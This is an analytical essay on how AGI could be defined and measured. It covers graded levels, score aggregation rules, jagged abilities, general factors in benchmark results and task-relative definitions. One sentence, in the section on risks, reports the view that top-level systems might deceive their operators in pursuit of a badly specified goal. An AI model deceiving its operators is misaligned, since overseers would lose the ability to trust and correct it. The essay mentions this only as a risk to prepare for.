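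All three rules have some support in the paper. Morris and colleagues write that a system that passes the majority of a benchmark at some level can be assumed to have that level of generality. They also mention a 90 per cent rule as an example but hesitate to adopt it. They expect the right share to be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100, because people's abilities are uneven too. And they write that finding tasks that people can typically do and a system cannot is enough to show that the system is not an AGI at a given level, which comes close to requiring it to pass every task.

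They also leave open whether some tasks should be required. The system in the example is worst at learning, which they consider essential to generality, so a strict examiner might not put it in the general column. Averaging the scores would avoid the choice between "most" and "all", but it has other problems.

### Where newer systems stand

The writer Benjamin Todd notes in *Do we already have AGI?* that the paper's 2025 update still rated the best systems Emerging. He agreed in early 2026 that they fell short of Competent, because they were worse than almost everyone at managing anything that takes more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom. He also wrote that they often failed at simple web navigation, a claim that has dated quickly. Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* (2026) quotes Brockman as saying that GPT-6 Astra gets around web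 pages "often at superhuman speed".

Brockman did not put Astra on DeepMind's grid, and neither did Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, when he announced that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, did assign Astra a level, but on Forrester's own scale. Its "competent AGI" works effectively within a specific domain under close supervision, which could describe a narrow system on DeepMind's grid, so "competent" means something very different on the two scales. Legg and two of Google's other AI leaders, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, introduced the DeepMind Institute that autumn with the words "As we near AGI", so they evidently didn't think it had arrived.

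Astra is hard to place on the grid because most of its test results aren't percentiles. It scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, but the grid requires its percentile among people who are good at using computers. The closest match is its result on ARC-AGI-3, which puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments where it must discover the rules and the goal. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of the levels. This compares Astra directly with people, but only on one kind of task.

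Whether Astra counts as a Competent AGI probably depends on the same choice as in the example. Someone who requires only a bare majority of tasks, drawn mainly from office work, could make a good case that it already does. That case is much harder to make under a rule that allows few exceptions, because Astra is far worse than ordinary people at judging what pictures imply. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody could find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do" and Astra can't. If he is right, Astra fails the "all tasks" rule, but a handful of such failures wouldn't disqualify it under the "most tasks" rule.

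### Why think it is a matter of degree?

The view that general intelligence comes in degrees needs more evidence than a list of levels, because an all-or-nothing property can also be divided into stages. Doctors divide pregnancy into trimesters, for example, but a person is either pregnant or not.

Some of that evidence comes from the history of language models. They have become better at a great many tasks over several years, and it is hard to name the month when they became general. Models from 2023 wrote passable short essays, and OpenAI claims, according to Fried's report, that Astra can draft a tax return from a wage statement and lay out a circuit board. Some of the sudden leaps came from how researchers scored the tests, as in the five-digit arithmetic example.

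ARC-AGI-3 looks like an exception. Forrester describes it as having gone from unsolvable to solved in six months, and working out the rules of a strange game is close to what Ruthenis means by general intelligence. But Astra's score depended on the software that connected it to the test. It scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard software, which carries forward only the notes a model saves, and 99.9 per cent with software that also preserved its reasoning between requests. Even if a mechanism for handling new concepts had switched on inside Astra, it still needed that preserved reasoning to get the last third of the points. AGI Society adds that ARC Prize warns against treating a near-perfect score as proof of AGI, and that no generally accepted test for AGI exists.

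The lack of an accepted test is weak evidence for degrees, however. Ruthenis also thinks that no external test would reveal his threshold, and he concludes only that it is hard to see. Gradual improvement is compatible with a threshold too, just as a bridge gets longer metre by metre but nobody can cross it until it reaches the other bank. The best reply is that, unlike an unfinished bridge, the language models of 2023 were already useful for a wide range of work, and each later model did more of it. So a system can evidently have part of what we want from general intelligence. Deutsch would answer that he never used the term to mean usefulness.

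A mathematical definition gives the graded view its purest form. In 2007 Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed to score an agent on how well it achieves its goals in every environment that a computer could simulate. The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all the environments μ. V is the reward that the agent can expect in an environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), another Google DeepMind paper, places AGI at roughly the level of the median human on this scale, superintelligence far above it, and a theoretical best possible agent at the very end. Since the scale is continuous, the paper argues, nobody needs to fix the exact score at which AGI begins.

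The definition shows that "more generally intelligent" can have a precise meaning, but real systems might still cluster at two points on the scale with nothing in between, as Deutsch would expect. We can't make the measurements that would settle this, because no program can compute K for every environment.

### Risks and uses along the way

The Levels of AGI also have a practical purpose, because Morris and colleagues think each level has its own dangers, and a government that prepared only for AGI's arrival would miss the earlier ones. Below the Expert level, they expect most harm to come from how people use the systems, whether maliciously or by accident. An Expert AGI would make fewer mistakes but could replace workers in one industry after another. They expect the most extreme risks, such as a system deceiving its operators in pursuit of a badly specified goal, mainly at the top two levels.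 The order in which a system acquires skills also matters, since one that mastered chemical engineering before sound ethical reasoning could be dangerous even with a low overall rating.

"Levels of AGI" treats autonomy separately, with six levels of its own. At the first level, a person works without AI. At the next four, the AI serves as a tool, a consultant that acts only when asked, an equal collaborator, and an expert that takes the lead. At the sixth, it is an agent that works alone. A more capable AI can be given more autonomy, but it doesn't have to be. A teacher may want pupils to write without AI, however good it is, and the authors expect some people to keep driving for pleasure even when cars can drive themselves.

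"Levels of AGI" (2023) suggested that fully autonomous assistants would probably have to wait for superintelligence or Virtuoso AGI, which performs at the 99th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks. That now looks too cautious. OpenAI promotes Astra partly for its ability to take over a user's computer and complete tasks, and hardly anyone would call Astra a Virtuoso. Self-driving taxis have a great deal of autonomy but can only drive. A system's AGI level is therefore a poor guide to how much people will let it do alone, and a regulator would have to look at autonomy directly.

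All of this is a good argument for watching the stages before AGI, but someone who believes in a threshold can accept it. Deutsch, for example, could agree that a program with no general intelligence may put people out of work. The argument shows that many of a system's effects depend on things other than whether it is an AGI, but it leaves open whether being an AGI is a matter of degree. That may not matter to someone who wants a definition mainly for managing risks.

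### Levels are thresholds too

Each level has its own threshold, which can be as arbitrary as a single threshold for AGI. The imaginary system's press releases were at the 91st percentile. If they slipped to the 89th, only five of its ten scores would reach the Expert standard, and under the majority rule the whole system would drop to Competent.

Someone who uses levels can reply that such a mistake matters less when there are several lines. A borderline system ends up one grade too high or too low, whereas under a yes-or-no definition the mistake changes whether it counts as AGI at all. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses definitions by how well they could settle a disputed claim, adds that having several levels makes it harder to move the goalposts. It also finds that the link between percentiles and levels needs more detail, and that no fixed procedure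 governs changes to the levels or the benchmarks. Google DeepMind wrote the scheme, still helps revise it, and builds some of the systems it would rate. The paper presents this as a fact about governance and does not accuse the company of rigging the ratings.

Supporters of the graded view still tend to treat one line as special. Morris and colleagues write that reaching Competent AGI may bring rapid social change. Todd says the choice of line is "ultimately" arbitrary, but gives a reason to draw it at the human level. He argues that an AI with a narrower range of abilities than ours remains a tool that makes workers more productive, while one that could do nearly everything a person does would be more like an addition to the workforce, and might speed up economic growth in a way that electricity and computers never did. If he is right, the line marks a change in the economy and so is not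 arbitrary, but it need not correspond to any sudden change in the machine.

The levels settle the argument over whether AGI has already arrived, though perhaps too easily. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wrote in 2023 that it had, and Morris and colleagues interpret this as the claim that Emerging AGI had arrived, which they accept. OpenAI's definition corresponds to Virtuoso AGI, so someone who uses it could deny that AGI had arrived without contradicting that claim. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which level should be called AGI. But under this scheme an AI no better than an unskilled person is already a kind of AGI, which many people would find misleading.

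### Degrees of generality

Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard. That range can vary by degree, but the grid, which has six rows, has only two columns, "narrow" and "general". AlphaGo, which plays only Go, is in the same column as AlphaZero, which also learned chess and shogi.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, call the grid a valuable starting point but think generality comes "in degrees rather than as a binary property". They propose five levels above zero:

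| Level | What the system can do | Their examples |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | Master one task, with no transfer even to closely related ones | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | Master a group of closely related tasks, such as board games | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Work successfully in several domains that need different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| G.4 | Work successfully in the majority of human cognitive domains | None |
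| G.5 | Do the entire range of human cognitive tasks | None |

This repairs the fault, since AlphaZero can now rank above AlphaGo and a self-driving car need not share a level with either a chess program or a chatbot. But each level covers a very wide range of ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, could operate a computer and ChatGPT-3.5, released in 2022, could not, yet both are at G.3. The improvement appears only in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's separate ratings for autonomy, influence on the outside world and the complexity of the goals a system can pursue. The new levels also depend on how one divides human thinking into domains. If all office work is one domain, a system needs to do much more to reach a majority of domains than if accounting, drafting and scheduling are three. And because the definitions use words such as "master" and "successfully", the levels still partly measure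 performance, though they were meant to measure range.

### Progress towards what?

A scale can also measure progress without making clear what the progress is towards. Morris and colleagues deliberately proposed no benchmark, because they thought many more people should help choose the tasks, and they wanted a "living" benchmark to which testers keep adding. The grid therefore specifies how well a system must do but not at which tasks, and a company could move up it by improving at whatever tasks its examiners happen to include. When Google DeepMind announced the framework of Burnell and colleagues in March 2026, it conceded that the field still lacked empirical tools for evaluating general intelligence. Leaving the tasks unspecified is a serious fault in the grid, but a graded view with an agreed set of tasks would not have it.

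OpenAI's own scale has a similar difficulty. *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (Goldman, 2024) describes five stages that the company had shown its employees: chatbots; "reasoners", which solve basic problems as well as someone with a doctorate but no tools; agents that can take actions; innovators that can help with inventions; and AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. OpenAI placed itself at the first stage, close to the second.

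DeepMind's levels measure how well a system performs across tasks of all kinds. OpenAI's levels rank kinds of work, so a system's level depends on what it does rather than on its percentile. OpenAI's scale is easier to picture, but it assumes that the stages come in order. It ranks innovators above agents, which implies that a machine must become good at acting by itself before it can help discover anything. But Astra has helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers, even though it still fails more than a quarter of the computer tasks in OSWorld 2.0.

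Goldman's main complaint is that OpenAI labels none of its five stages AGI. AGI could be the fourth stage, the fifth or a sixth that OpenAI had not announced. The omission mattered because, under the terms she describes, Microsoft's licence covered only the technology OpenAI built before AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached it. The board would eventually have to make a yes-or-no decision, however many stages the company used to track its progress.

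## Turning uneven abilities into one verdict

It would be easier to decide whether an AI system is AGI if systems were about equally good at everything. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models that match experts on many hard tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) traces the metaphor to a 2023 field experiment with management consultants, in which AI substantially improved their work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar.

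Jaggedness also occurs within a single kind of task, when a model answers one question correctly and then gets a nearly identical one wrong with equal confidence. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) reproduces something like this in small neural networks that learned to predict the next item in a sequence. Their predictions were almost perfect on ordinary sequences, but they misplaced up to a quarter of the probability on sequences the researchers constructed to be awkward. Their average performance did not reveal these errors.

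### A score out of a hundred

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) turns the comparison with a well-educated adult into a test. The test's structure comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, which underlies most modern intelligence tests. The theory draws on over a century of research in which psychologists have given people many tests and looked at which scores rise and fall together. It arranges the abilities inferred from these patterns in layers, with narrow ones such as spatial scanning at the bottom, broad ones such as reasoning in the middle, and general intelligence at the top.

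The test has ten domains, adapted from the broad abilities and worth 10 points each. A total of 100 means AGI.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 |
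| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around a friend's dates | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list and reverse it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the ending of yesterday's story | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Pick the higher of two notes | 0 | 6 |
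| Speed | Find the largest number in a row | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's worst domain was long-term memory storage, where it scored zero on every part. It also scored zero on several parts of other domains, including avoiding invented facts, mentally rotating shapes, remembering sounds and keeping a rhythm.

These scores are now old. Hendrycks and colleagues' website lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and nobody seems to have published a total for a 2026 model. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still uses the 2025 table. GPT-6 Astra's results on other tests are uneven too, but they can't be converted into this score.

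*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* credits the test with using ten domains fixed in advance by psychological theory, so a company can't drop the domains its system fails without declaring a revision. The paper also criticizes the definition for leaving open whether performing well when prompted is enough.

The weights are harder to defend. Transcribing speech is worth 4 points, while working out an unstated rule from feedback is worth 1. Ruthenis, who thinks general intelligence is a mechanism for handling new concepts, would presumably reverse these weights. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that other weights could be reasonable. They also explain that a score of 100 means mastery of everything tested, which is more than a college degree implies. They don't report scores for a sample of people, but I doubt many graduates would get full marks for calculus, musical judgment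 and reaction time.

### Averages and weakest links

Adding up points lets strengths make up for weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 with no long-term memory and would have a form of "amnesia". They compare a mind to an engine, whose worst part limits its power.

An ordinary average is only one way to combine ten numbers. It belongs to a family called the generalised means:

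M_p = ((1/n) Σ x_i^p)^(1/p)

Here the x_i are the n scores, and p controls how far a high score can make up for a low one. Lower values of p give low scores more influence. When p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. At p = 0 it is undefined, but its limit is the geometric mean, the nth root of the scores' product. At p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity the result approaches the lowest score.

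Imagine one system that scores 100 in nine domains and 10 in the tenth, and another that scores 91 in all ten:

| Rule | p | Nine scores of 100 and one of 10 | Ten scores of 91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 91 | 91 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 79 | 91 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 53 | 91 |
| Minimum | −∞ | 10 | 91 |

If AGI requires a score of 90, the even system qualifies under every rule. The uneven one qualifies only under the arithmetic mean.

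The choice of rule also affects whether progress looks gradual or sudden. Suppose a system starts at zero in all ten domains, and its developers perfect one domain a year. The arithmetic mean rises by 10 points every year, while the minimum stays at zero for nine years and then jumps to 100. The same history looks gradual under one rule and sudden under the other, although the last improvement was no bigger than the rest. This gives the threshold view some support without assuming that any mechanism switches on, but it's a much weaker view than Deutsch's or Ruthenis's, since the threshold exists only because we require all ten abilities.

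With a pass mark of 100, the rule for combining domain scores does not affect which systems pass. No domain score can exceed 100, so under every rule a system needs ten perfect scores to total 100. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition is therefore a strict threshold at the top of a graded scale. The rule matters when measuring how close a system has come, or when people lower the pass mark to a score that real adults could reach.

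Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate competence in every essential domain. His measure averages the generalized mean M_p over all values of p from −1 to 1. A system with ten equal scores keeps its arithmetic mean, but uneven scores lower the result a lot. GPT-4 falls from 27 to 7 and GPT-5 from 58 to 24. Fourati's arithmetic mean of 58 for GPT-5 is one point above the published total.

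Much of that fall comes from the single zero for memory storage. One zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other scores are, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number and reports a geometric mean of 16 for GPT-5. With a number a hundred times larger, the mean would have been about 25. The coherence measure is similarly sensitive. The uneven system in the table would score about 77, but just under 40 if its weakest domain dropped from 10 to zero. That drop may make little practical difference, since a memory a tenth as good as a person's may not be much more useful than none.

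Fourati also considers what would happen if GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0 to 30. Its average would increase by only three points, but its coherence score would rise from 24 to about 55. He sees such large gains as a sign that the measure rewards fixing the worst weaknesses. That's reasonable, but a modest improvement in one domain would then look like a breakthrough in general intelligence.

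To support GPT-5's score of 24, Fourati notes that it is close to the 10 to 18 per cent that versions of the model got on ARC-AGI-2, a separate set of visual reasoning puzzles. This is weak evidence, because easier puzzles would have produced higher percentages without any change in GPT-5. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 67 when Fourati applied his measure to 17 other benchmarks, but the two scores aren't directly comparable, because those benchmarks don't test whether a model remembers anything from one day to the next. Fourati warns that a score covers only the abilities tested.

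The result of a strict rule also depends on how finely we divide abilities. GPT-5 got 7 points out of 10 for reasoning, but that is the total for five parts, one of which was zero. When Fourati combines the parts with a weighted geometric mean, the reasoning score drops from 70 per cent to 19 per cent. Every system and every person will score zero on something if we divide abilities finely enough.

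Strict rules also give implausible results for some people. A blind adult would score zero for visual processing, so her geometric mean and her minimum would both be zero, yet nobody thinks blind people lack general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues think a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. Anyone who wants to judge a system by its weakest ability therefore has to decide which abilities are essential, and learning and memory seem more essential than sight.

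Blind people manage partly by using other abilities in place of sight, and AI developers rely on substitutes too. They give a model with no lasting memory a huge amount of text to reread, and they connect a model that invents facts to a search engine. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create a false impression of generality. Rereading takes a lot of computation, and it won't scale to work that builds on weeks of experience. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, takes the opposite view of tools, comparing a test of a tool-using model without its tools to measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding her to write.

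Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and give the human participants the same access. They admit that this causes problems for some tests. A history quiz, for example, doesn't measure memory if everyone can look up the answers. For a verdict on AGI, it seems best to judge a workaround by its results. A system that keeps notes on Monday's card game and plays properly on Tuesday has done what we wanted. If it has to reread a year of notes before every hand, a time limit will expose the weakness.

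### Profiles instead of totals

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the ten domain scores along with the total. The framework that Burnell and colleagues proposed at Google DeepMind in March 2026 has no total. It describes a system by its profile across ten faculties. Eight are basic:

- perception
- generation, which means producing text, speech or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
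- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowledge and control of one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting habitual responses

The other two faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. Creativity is not a faculty, and neither is speed, because speed depends partly on hardware.

Examiners would give the system a wide range of tasks that its developers had never seen, and an independent party would check the tasks and the results. The examiners would then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to their sample of adults who have finished secondary school. For each faculty, the profile would show what percentage of these adults the system outperformed. That percentage would be more informative than GPT-5's score of 4 out of 10 for visual processing, from which we can't tell how many adults would have done worse.

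So far this is only a plan. The published profiles describe imaginary systems, and Burnell and colleagues think good tests are still missing for much of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. Combining scores is also a problem within each faculty, because examiners have to turn many task results into one percentile.

Burnell and colleagues describe a system that scores above the human median in all ten faculties as matching at least half the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but far fewer than half of the people would score above the median in all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would. If the scores followed bell curves and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, about one in eleven would. The standard is therefore much higher than typical human performance, and how much higher depends on how strongly human abilities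 are correlated.

### Do AI abilities go together?

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look different. He explained this with a single underlying factor, *g*, for general intelligence. Statisticians measure such a factor by looking for the one number per person that best accounts for all of that person's scores. According to Krakauer, the factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation between people. Psychologists still disagree about whether *g* is a real capacity in the mind or just a convenient summary.

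Krakauer ran the same analysis on AI models released between 2019 and 2025, treating each model as a test-taker. He collected results for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the possible scores were missing. His main analysis used the 19 models with results on all five core tests, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. One factor accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in their scores.

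Some of this is because newer models are better at nearly everything, just as older children are both taller and better at spelling. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the figure dropped to 77 per cent, still well above the usual human range.

Other analyses also find a large factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that one factor accounts for 75 per cent of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews an earlier study that found 65.6 per cent. The research group Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.68 even between benchmarks of different kinds. Its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also finds a possible second factor, of borderline statistical significance. Models that score high on this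 factor tend to be good at acting as agents but bad at vision and perhaps mathematics.

Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened. It accounted for 92 per cent of the variation on the five tests among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 77 per cent among seven models from the following six months. He attributes this to laboratories starting to specialise instead of all building ever larger models. That is plausible, but seven models is a very small sample. He also reports a fall to 64 per cent on four of the tests after September 2024, but that figure rests on only four models. His statistical checks don't confirm a second factor in any period he could test.

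He also claims that the general factor hides trade-offs between abilities. Once he removes it, seven of the ten correlations between the five tests become negative, with an average of −0.24. But the removal itself may produce most of this effect. The five tests contribute almost equally to the factor, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's own average. Each model's remainders must then add up to about zero, so a model that is above its average on one test has to be below it on another. With five tests, this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25. The more interesting result is that competition mathematics still correlates positively with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming.

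A strong general factor is compatible with jagged abilities. Suppose that three models score 60, 75 and 90 for knowledge, and 2, 3 and 4 for long-term memory. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, so a single factor explains all the differences between the models, even though all three have terrible memories. If every model scored zero for memory, that test would drop out of the analysis because there would be no differences to explain. The general factor is a good reason to believe that some models are better than others across many tests, but someone who wants to average the scores also needs a reason to think that the best model has no serious gaps, and the factor doesn't provide one.

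### What human tests leave out

The same limitation affects the theory that Hendrycks and colleagues started from. Psychologists built it by studying differences between people, so it can easily miss an ability that all healthy adults share. For example, designers of adult intelligence tests have no reason to check whether a candidate still recognises the examiner after a lunch break. A machine could lack this kind of ability, and tests made for people might never reveal it.

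*The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) argues that human tests can't properly measure language models at all. Part of its evidence is that eight models all got full marks on the same 50 knowledge questions. The paper calculates the odds of this by chance as about one in 10^120, but that figure would matter only if the models had been guessing. More likely, the questions were too easy for models trained on so much text, and harder ones might have shown differences between them.

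Tests for patients with brain damage may be more useful than ordinary intelligence tests, because doctors use them to find out which normal abilities someone has lost. Hendrycks and colleagues include one, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person has to work out how to sort cards while being told only "right" or "wrong". GPT-5 got no points for this ability. But these tests cover only the losses that doctors have seen in people. Legg's test deals with this better than any fixed list of domains, because it ends with an open-ended search for failures.

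## General at which tasks, and compared with whom

Even in Legg's open-ended search for failures, someone has to decide which tasks to include. On the task-relative view, any claim of general intelligence is incomplete until the speaker names the tasks, how much each one counts, the resources the system may use and the people it has to match.

Suppose two systems take a test of mathematical proofs and a test of office work:

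| | Proofs | Office work | Total if proofs count 20% and office work 80% | Total if proofs count 80% and office work 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 95 | 40 | 51 | 84 |
| System B | 60 | 70 | 68 | 62 |

An insurance company might choose the first set of weights and rank B higher, while a mathematics institute might choose the second and rank A higher. The systems tie when proofs get about 46 per cent of the weight. More testing wouldn't settle which system ranks higher, because the company and the institute already agree about what each system can do.

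The weights matter only because each system is better than the other at something. If A had scored 75 for office work, it would beat B under any weights. Bennett compares systems in this way, counting one as more adaptable than another if it completes every task the other completes and more. His rule needs no weights, but it can't rank A against B, and it will often be unable to rank other jagged systems.

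### The search for neutral weights

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines an environment as anything that exchanges signals with an agent. The environment sends an observation and a reward, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up in a toss of two coins. "One" is the best guess if the coins are fair, but a good agent will change its guess once it notices that they are biased. Legg and Hutter wanted to give each environment a weight that did not depend on anyone's interests, so their measure of intelligence halves the weight for each extra bit in the shortest program that simulates the environment.

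There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter justify favouring the simple ones with Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Nearly everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula also fits these numbers and gives 58. Giving simple environments more weight rewards agents that make the simple guess.

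Some of the results are sensible. Deep Blue gets a very low score because chess is a single, fairly complex environment and the program can do nothing else. A crude learner that records which actions have brought rewards, and usually repeats them, scores higher. Legg and Hutter weren't sure that people would do especially well, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses.

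*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. That appeal seems to leave a gap, because a preference for simple hypotheses helps an agent guess what sort of environment it is in but doesn't imply that success in simple environments is worth more. Doctors, for example, work in complicated environments, and few patients would want them to be tested mainly on simple tasks such as guessing coin flips.

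Someone who accepts the razor still has to choose a reference machine, Legg and Hutter's term for the computer that runs the programs, because a program's length depends on it. If the machine has a built-in instruction for chess, a very short program can specify chess, so chess gets more weight and Deep Blue's score goes up. Any universal machine can imitate any other with a translation program, so changing machines lengthens the shortest programs by at most the length of that translator, but even small changes in length matter. If the program for one environment becomes four bits shorter relative to another, their relative weight changes by a factor of 16, which is enough to turn weights of 20 and 80 into 80 and 20.

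Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how far a bad choice of reference machine can distort the scores. Their main example is AIXI, Hutter's theoretical ideal agent, which gets the highest possible score if it uses the same reference machine as the measure. They construct an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to no reward from then on, while any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. They then choose a reference machine for the measure that gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the total weight. AIXI scores at most 0.001 on that measure, and an agent that begins differently scores at least 0.999. A similar method can give any policy that a computer could follow, including doing nothing, a score as close to the maximum as they like.

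Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural, and nobody would choose one in good faith. Legg and Hutter had expected the choice among simple machines to make little difference to the ranking of highly intelligent agents. They may be right, but nobody has found a neutral way to say which machines are natural. We could allow only those that a standard machine can imitate with a short program, but then we would have to choose the standard machine.

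The human weighting that Legg later recommended to Patel amounts to choosing a reference machine that emphasises the environments people live in. This is reasonable, but it gives up one of the original attractions of the measure, since *Universal Intelligence* had described the measure as "in no way anthropocentric".

### Is AGI undefined without a list of tasks?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that the dependence on tasks is unavoidable. He defines AGI as a relation between an agent and four other things:

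- a family of possible tasks
- a distribution, which fixes how often each task comes up
- a way of scoring performance
- a budget of computing power, memory, practice, time and tools

Relative to these, an agent must meet nine requirements. It must do well on most tasks, learn quickly, benefit from earlier tasks, combine its skills and cope with small changes. It must also pursue goals, use tools well, judge its own chances of success and respect constraints. Majumdar concludes that a claim of AGI that leaves out the four items is undefined rather than false.

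The budget is a difference from *Universal Intelligence*, which ignores how much computation an agent uses. Legg and Hutter point out that we wouldn't call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller. That seems right about the word "intelligence", but an employer considering whether a system can replace an accountant will care whether it needs a data centre to do the job.

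Majumdar's central theorem is that the same agent can be an AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. To prove it, he takes one task that an agent does well and one that it does badly, and imagines two worlds that each contain only one of them. System A, for example, would reach a pass mark of 90 in a world with only proofs but not in one with only office work. Such worlds are a strange test of generality, and a definition could exclude them by requiring a wide mixture of tasks. Verdicts could still differ between the remaining mixtures, but only for agents whose performance is uneven enough.

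Another theorem is that, for any finite list of tasks, an agent's lowest possible average under any distribution is its score on its worst task. Majumdar infers that every definition with a fixed pass mark needs a distribution, but a definition that requires the agent to pass every task doesn't need one. A system that scores at least 90 on every task will average at least 90, whatever weights the distribution gives the tasks. Legg's rule that a single failure disqualifies a system also needs a list of tasks but no weights.

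Majumdar also claims that "arbitrarily small" changes in the mixture of tasks can stop an agent from counting as an AGI. Suppose an AGI may fail up to 5 per cent of tasks, and an agent fails none. It stops being an AGI if we replace 6 per cent of the mixture with a task it can't do, but not if we replace only 4 per cent. A tiny change matters only to an agent that was already close to the limit, and every definition with a pass mark has such borderline cases. A related theorem about robustness has a similar flaw, because it counts any loss of performance as a violation, although Majumdar's definition lets an agent do worse on a certain share of tasks.

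In his result on transfer, the expected gap between an agent's average score on n practice tasks and its average on new ones is at most √(2I/n), where I measures how much information the agent has absorbed from the practice tasks. This limit covers only new tasks from the same distribution, although he presents it as a limit on generalisation across families of tasks. Since this limit shrinks as n grows, the result is mostly a reason to trust a large test.

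Majumdar claims that no program can correctly decide, for every agent, whether it is an AGI. He concludes that an AI can't certify itself or its successors, and that plans for AI to improve itself by relying on such certificates are "ill-posed". His argument uses Rice's theorem, which says that no program can correctly tell, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. The theorem depends on some programs running forever, but Majumdar's agents have limited budgets. If there are finitely many tasks and every run has to stop, an examiner could in principle run the agent on all of them. Even where the theorem applies, it excludes only a method that works for every program, and does not rule out correctly assessing a particular agent.

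Majumdar calls forecasts of AGI's arrival category errors. This criticism is fair when a forecast leaves AGI undefined, but Legg's forecast includes a range of tasks, a reference group and a test.

### Is human intelligence general?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, doubts that even people have general intelligence. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, quotes him as saying that we can talk about rat-level, cat-level or human-level intelligence, but there is "no such thing as general intelligence". LeCun says we think we are general because we can't imagine the tasks beyond our comprehension.

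LeCun gives the example of sight. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain, whose local connections suit the normal arrangement of the image. Suppose a surgeon gave a baby a device that shuffled the fibres in a fixed, random way. The same information would reach the brain, but LeCun is certain that the child would never learn to see as well as other people. Nobody has tried this. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC tests, gives a milder example that has been tested. When asked for the longest route through a set of cities instead of the shortest, people do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest city next.

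In December 2025, Hassabis replied to LeCun that he was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepts that any finite system must specialise to some extent. But he thinks brains are extremely general, and that with enough time, memory and data, brains could in principle learn anything computable.

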